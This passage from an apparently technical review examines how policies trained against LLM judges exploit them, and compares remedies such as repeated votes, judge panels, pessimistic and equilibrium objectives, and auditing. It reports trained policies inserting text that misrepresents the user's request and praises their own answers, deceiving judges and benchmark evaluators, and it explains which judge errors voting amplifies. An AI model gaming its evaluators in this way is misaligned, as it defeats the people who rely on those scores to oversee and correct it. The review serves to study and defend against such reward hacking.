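The win rate of the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge rose under that judge but fell under the gold evaluator. For the policy trained with the reasoning judge, both win rates rose, so it would seem to have improved by the test for exploitation described at the start.

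But its outputs contained text aimed at the judge, which misrepresented the user's request and praised the policy's own answer. This text also deceived the gold evaluator and GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, the policy's style-adjusted scores were 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's much stronger o3 model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that one fixed text that ignored every prompt could achieve an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on a similar benchmark.

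Misrepresenting the request may be especially effective when the judge compares two outputs rather than scoring each alone. It can make the policy's answer look better and also make the other answer look worse, because the other answer seems to have missed something the user wanted.

However, Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast with judges that scored one output at a time. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up doing badly under the gold evaluator. Those trained with reasoning judges did well, but the researchers found that they were also deceiving it. One such policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts but only 39.1% on its difficult prompts. The policy trained on pairs scored higher, perhaps because it had learned to deceive more effectively, but its judge was also twice as large, and Arena-Hard itself compares outputs in pairs. Training with a pairwise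 judge took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues did not run larger experiments.

The gold evaluator's reasoning seems to have been important for training the judges. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges for single outputs without it, policies trained against those judges did badly under the gold evaluator. A judge that learns from an evaluator's reasoning may also learn the evaluator's weaknesses, so a policy that deceives one can deceive the other.

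### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong, so pairs of equal quality are common. The quality of a story or an image varies more gradually, so when the judge is forced to choose, there is more often a real difference between the two outputs. In Landesberg's data on general prompts, the reference scores were tied in 16% of pairs, compared with at least 58% in the calculation for mathematics.

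The measures of success also differ. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, whereas the scores favouring pairs came mostly from other models. Such scores can be badly wrong. The model whose responses had turned into gibberish in Jia and colleagues' experiment scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, while the copy trained on pairs scored 8.29. Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can mislead even a strong evaluator that was not directly used to train it. The oversaturated images and the gibberish are more convincing evidence of exploitation, because people could see them.

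The judges also differed in ways other than whether they saw one output or two. Only two of the training comparisons used the same judging model throughout, and these two tested different arguments for judging in pairs. Wang and colleagues converted scores into win rates, but the model still rated each image alone, so it could not use one image to find faults in another. Their result supports the argument that relative rewards discard misleading differences between scores. Kenton and colleagues tested whether seeing a rival solution makes a judge harder to fool, and on mathematics problems it did not.

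## Whether repeated votes, several judges or a different objective help

Developers can respond to a fallible judge by asking it again, asking other judges, changing the training objective, or checking its verdicts against a more trusted source. Each remedy addresses only some kinds of error, and majority voting can make exploitation worse.

### Repeated votes

Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has, because it pushes every probability away from one half. Suppose a judge picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time and its errors are independent across queries. The majority of nine votes is then wrong about 10% of the time. But if the worse answer contains a feature that fools the judge 70% of the time, the majority picks that answer about 90% of the time.

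The last two rows of the table apply the same calculation to earlier examples of answers that are hard to judge.

| The worse answer | Wins a single vote | Wins a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Has no special feature | 30% | 10% |
| Has a feature that fools the judge | 70% | 90% |
| Is one unit worse, with an error spread of 3 | 37% | 21% |
| Has a serious flaw that the judge notices one time in five | 80% | 98% |

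When the judge's errors are symmetric, majority voting reduces how much a policy gains from writing answers that are hard to judge. When the judge usually misses the same flaw, voting increases that gain, and averaging scores works better. If the judge scores the flawed answer nine times and developers compare the average with the rival's score, noticing the flaw once is enough to make the flawed answer lose, so it wins only 13% of the time.

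Training can also use the share of votes as the reward. An answer that wins each vote with probability 0.7 earns 0.7 on average, whether the judge votes once or nine times. Using nine votes only reduces the reward's standard deviation, from 0.46 to 0.15. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, steadier rewards can make training respond more strongly to a feature that fools the judge. The policy in Kenton and colleagues' baseline learned to exploit a judge that voted eight times on each solution, although the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language.

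Majority votes can also hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a policy's answers are 0.1 Bradley–Terry units better than a rival's on nine prompts out of ten and 2 units worse on the tenth, and so worse on average. With single votes, the policy wins 48.4% of comparisons, and training correctly favours the rival. When each comparison is decided by a majority of nine votes, the policy wins 50.5%, and training favours it instead. The extra votes make a smooth judge behave more like an exact one, which picks the better answer however small the gap.

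How much repeated votes help depends on how often the judge's verdict changes between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate on average than a single run. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found little room for such gains with newer judges. They had five language models compare pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on, and collected three verdicts from each judge on about 500 of the pairs. All three verdicts were the same on 81% to 100% of these pairs, depending on the judge. The judges often disagreed with the users, but because their verdicts were mostly consistent, more votes could have removed only a small part of that disagreement.

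Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated votes. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. A standard formula converts the average correlation r among k votes into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.3. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

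### When asking again gives the same verdict

Repeated votes don't help if the judge always returns the same verdict on the same pair. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study how well an algorithm can rank n items in this situation. In their model, the judge's verdict on each pair is right with probability 1/2 + γ, and its errors on different pairs are independent.

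No algorithm can reliably recover the exact order, because there is only one noisy verdict on each pair of neighbouring items. Large mistakes are much less likely. A ranking that reverses d pairs can fit the verdicts as well as the true ranking only if at least half of those d verdicts are wrong. The probability of that is at most exp(−2dγ²), where γ is 0.5 minus the judge's error rate. If the judge errs 30% of the time, γ is 0.2. A ranking that swaps two neighbours then fits better than the true ranking 30% of the time, but for any particular ranking that reverses 100 pairs, the chance is at most about 0.03%.

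Braverman and Mossel prove that when n items are ranked to contradict the fewest verdicts, every item is very probably within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order of error. Both results assume that repeating a comparison gives the same verdict. If each repeat had a fresh, independent chance of error, an algorithm could recover the exact order by repeating comparisons.

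Comparing an output with many different rivals can therefore partly make up for a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair. However, the proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, and errors that a policy can trigger are not. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will rank answers by length, however many pairs it compares.

### Several judges

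Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimates that nine leading models provide about two independent votes. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

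The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

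More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little to close this gap. Using judges from different families didn't help much either, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same family.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with most annotators was not always wrong. But Kohli found a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, on pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. However, developers would need trusted labels to know which judge was best.

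*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges counted as only 1.41 effective votes, a measure of how much random variation a panel removes. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number of votes to 3.83 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%, because the small models made more mistakes. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the same mixture raised the majority's accuracy from 68.0% to 71.3%.

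How developers combine the votes also affects exploitation. Suppose that three of nine judges always prefer confident answers, while the other six choose at random between equally good ones. A confident answer then receives 67% of the votes on average but wins 89% of majority verdicts. Rewarding the share of votes therefore reinforces confidence less than rewarding the majority verdict. For evaluation, *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes rotating through the judges, which takes fewer judge calls than asking all of them about every output. In training, this would give each output the same average reward as asking the whole panel.

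Voting does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Zhou's policy, for example, fooled judges from other model families more often after training than before. Gupta and Joshi list judge panels among the remedies still untested in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how quickly a policy would find errors that a whole panel shares.

### Pessimism about sparse data

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that come from gaps in recorded comparisons. It uses a *preference model*, which takes two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer. Many such models can fit the recorded comparisons about equally well yet make different predictions about outputs that those comparisons barely cover. Pessimistic training raises the policy's win rate under whichever of these models gives it the lowest win rate.

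Suppose one output has won eight of ten comparisons and another has won 70 of 100. The first has the higher win rate, but at 95% confidence its true win rate could be as low as 49%, compared with about 62% for the second. A pessimistic learner therefore prefers the second output.

Pessimism can lead a policy to produce outputs that nobody has judged if the policy also has to guard against every possible opponent. Suppose A always beats B in the data and C never appears. C might beat A or lose to it, so the safest policy writes C half the time, as Gupta and colleagues show. They solve this by limiting the opponent to outputs that the data cover well. The policy then always writes A.

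The P3O algorithm trains the policy and the preference model together. The policy learns to beat a running average of its own earlier versions, while the preference model learns to lower the policy's win rate. A penalty keeps the preference model close to its original fit to the data.

Gupta and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and an 8-billion-parameter model to give helpful replies. They compared P3O with DPO, ordinary training against a reward model, and Nash-EMA, a method that seeks an equilibrium. The table shows how often the judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, preferred the best version of the P3O policy to the best version of each alternative.

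| Alternative | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| Ordinary reward-model training | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |

All three alternatives learned to write longer summaries, while P3O's stayed close to the average length of the preferred summaries in the data. The reward-model policy became wordier even though it stayed closer to the starting model than P3O did. Penalising distance from the starting model is therefore a crude safeguard, because how far a policy moves doesn't determine whether it gets better or worse.

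Nash-EMA beat P3O on helpful replies, but its replies were roughly 40–50% longer and more than half of them were lists. P3O did much better against Nash-EMA when the evaluator had to consider concision as well as helpfulness. The ranking therefore depends on whether extra length counts as a benefit, which a judgment from Gemini can't establish.

Pessimism also can't remove a bias that the data consistently support. If raters have favoured longer answers in thousands of comparisons, every preference model that fits those comparisons will rank longer answers higher too.

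### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Their objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

the minimum over all opponents π′ of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) identifies it with the von Neumann winner described earlier.

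Munos and colleagues give an example of how the equilibrium policy handles cyclic preferences. Suppose that 30% of raters prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B, and that each group is indifferent between the other pairs. As a group, the raters then prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B. A reward model scores A slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises reward writes only A. The equilibrium policy writes A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. A small change in the sizes of the groups changes these proportions only slightly, but it can make the reward-maximising policy switch to a different answer.

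Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains a policy against a blend of the current policy and the starting model. They tested several blends on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the evaluator. The policy trained with the best blend won 59% of comparisons with a policy trained only against itself, and 84% with a policy trained only to beat the starting model. The 84% result fits the earlier observation that a fixed reference becomes less useful as a policy improves. The same policy won 60% of comparisons with one from ordinary reward-model training, but Munos and colleagues caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because the two methods learned from different models of human preferences.

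Finding an equilibrium doesn't correct the judge's persistent errors, because the judge's preferences define the equilibrium. If the judge prefers padded answers, as in an earlier example, and the policy can pad any answer, the equilibrium policy always pads. An algorithm that finds the equilibrium more accurately will produce a policy that pads more consistently. The long, list-heavy replies of Nash-EMA in Gupta and colleagues' experiment may be an example.

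### Auditing the judge during training

A judge's error rates can change as the policy changes, so developers need to measure them on the policy's current outputs. Suppose a test before training showed that the judge chose the policy's answer 90% of the time when it was better than the opponent's and 10% of the time when it was worse. After training, the policy wins 70% of its comparisons. At the old error rates, its answers would be better 75% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. But if people check a sample of current comparisons and find that the policy's better answers still win 90% of the time while its worse answers now win 40%, the implied share is only 60%, because 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 is also 0.70.

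*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a human-labelled sample to correct for a judge's bias. Collecting more verdicts from the judge costs little, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the human-labelled sample.

Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a judge's error rates can shift substantially as the outputs it judges change. Without reference answers, one judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. In a study that trained a policy against a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65%. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

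A second judge is a poor substitute for human labels. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which users had a clear favourite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each identified the favourite in 22 pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring another judge to agree removed most of its mistakes but left only eight of the 23 pairs with a conclusion.

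Retesting a winning policy on new comparisons matters more when developers choose among many versions. If 20 versions are each compared 200 times with an opponent that is exactly as good, the luckiest version will typically win about 57% of its comparisons.

A random sample may miss rare errors that training would later exploit. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) searches for such errors by training two policies against a group of preference models. The first policy learns to write an answer on which the models agree. The second receives that answer and learns to write a competing one that makes the models disagree as much as possible. People could then label the comparisons that cause the most disagreement. In small tests with a simulated rater, the trained policies found more comparisons on which the preference models clearly reversed the rater's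 preference. The search can still miss errors that all the models share.

Retraining the judge on known errors can help for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search then found other strings that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Fixing margin-blindness and ties mostly requires changing the data. Raters can state how much better one output is, and developers can label ties or keep a fixed reference. The table compares the remedies, and its entries for hard-to-judge outputs, margins and ties are based mainly on calculation.

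| Remedy | Fresh noise | Triggerable error | Outputs made hard to judge | Margin-blindness | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of repeated votes | Reduces it | Worsens it if the feature wins most votes | Helps if errors are fresh and symmetric | Can worsen it | Strengthens any bias that decides them |
| Average of repeated votes | Reduces it | No change | No change | No change | Moves rewards towards one half if the judge is unbiased |
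| Average of several judges' votes | Reduces it, but less if errors are correlated | Helps if the judges' biases differ | Helps if some judges find the output clear | Little change | Moves rewards towards one half if biases differ |
| Pessimistic objective | Limits errors from sparse data | Helps only where data are sparse | Untested | No change | No change |
| Equilibrium objective | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change, though it handles cycles |
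| Audit with a gold evaluator | Retests expose lucky winners | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the evaluator measures margins | Detects small losses that add up |
| Stated size of each preference | No change | No change | No change | Reduces it | Can record a gap of zero |
| Labelled ties or a fixed reference | No change | Little change | No change | No change | Limits gains from near-ties |
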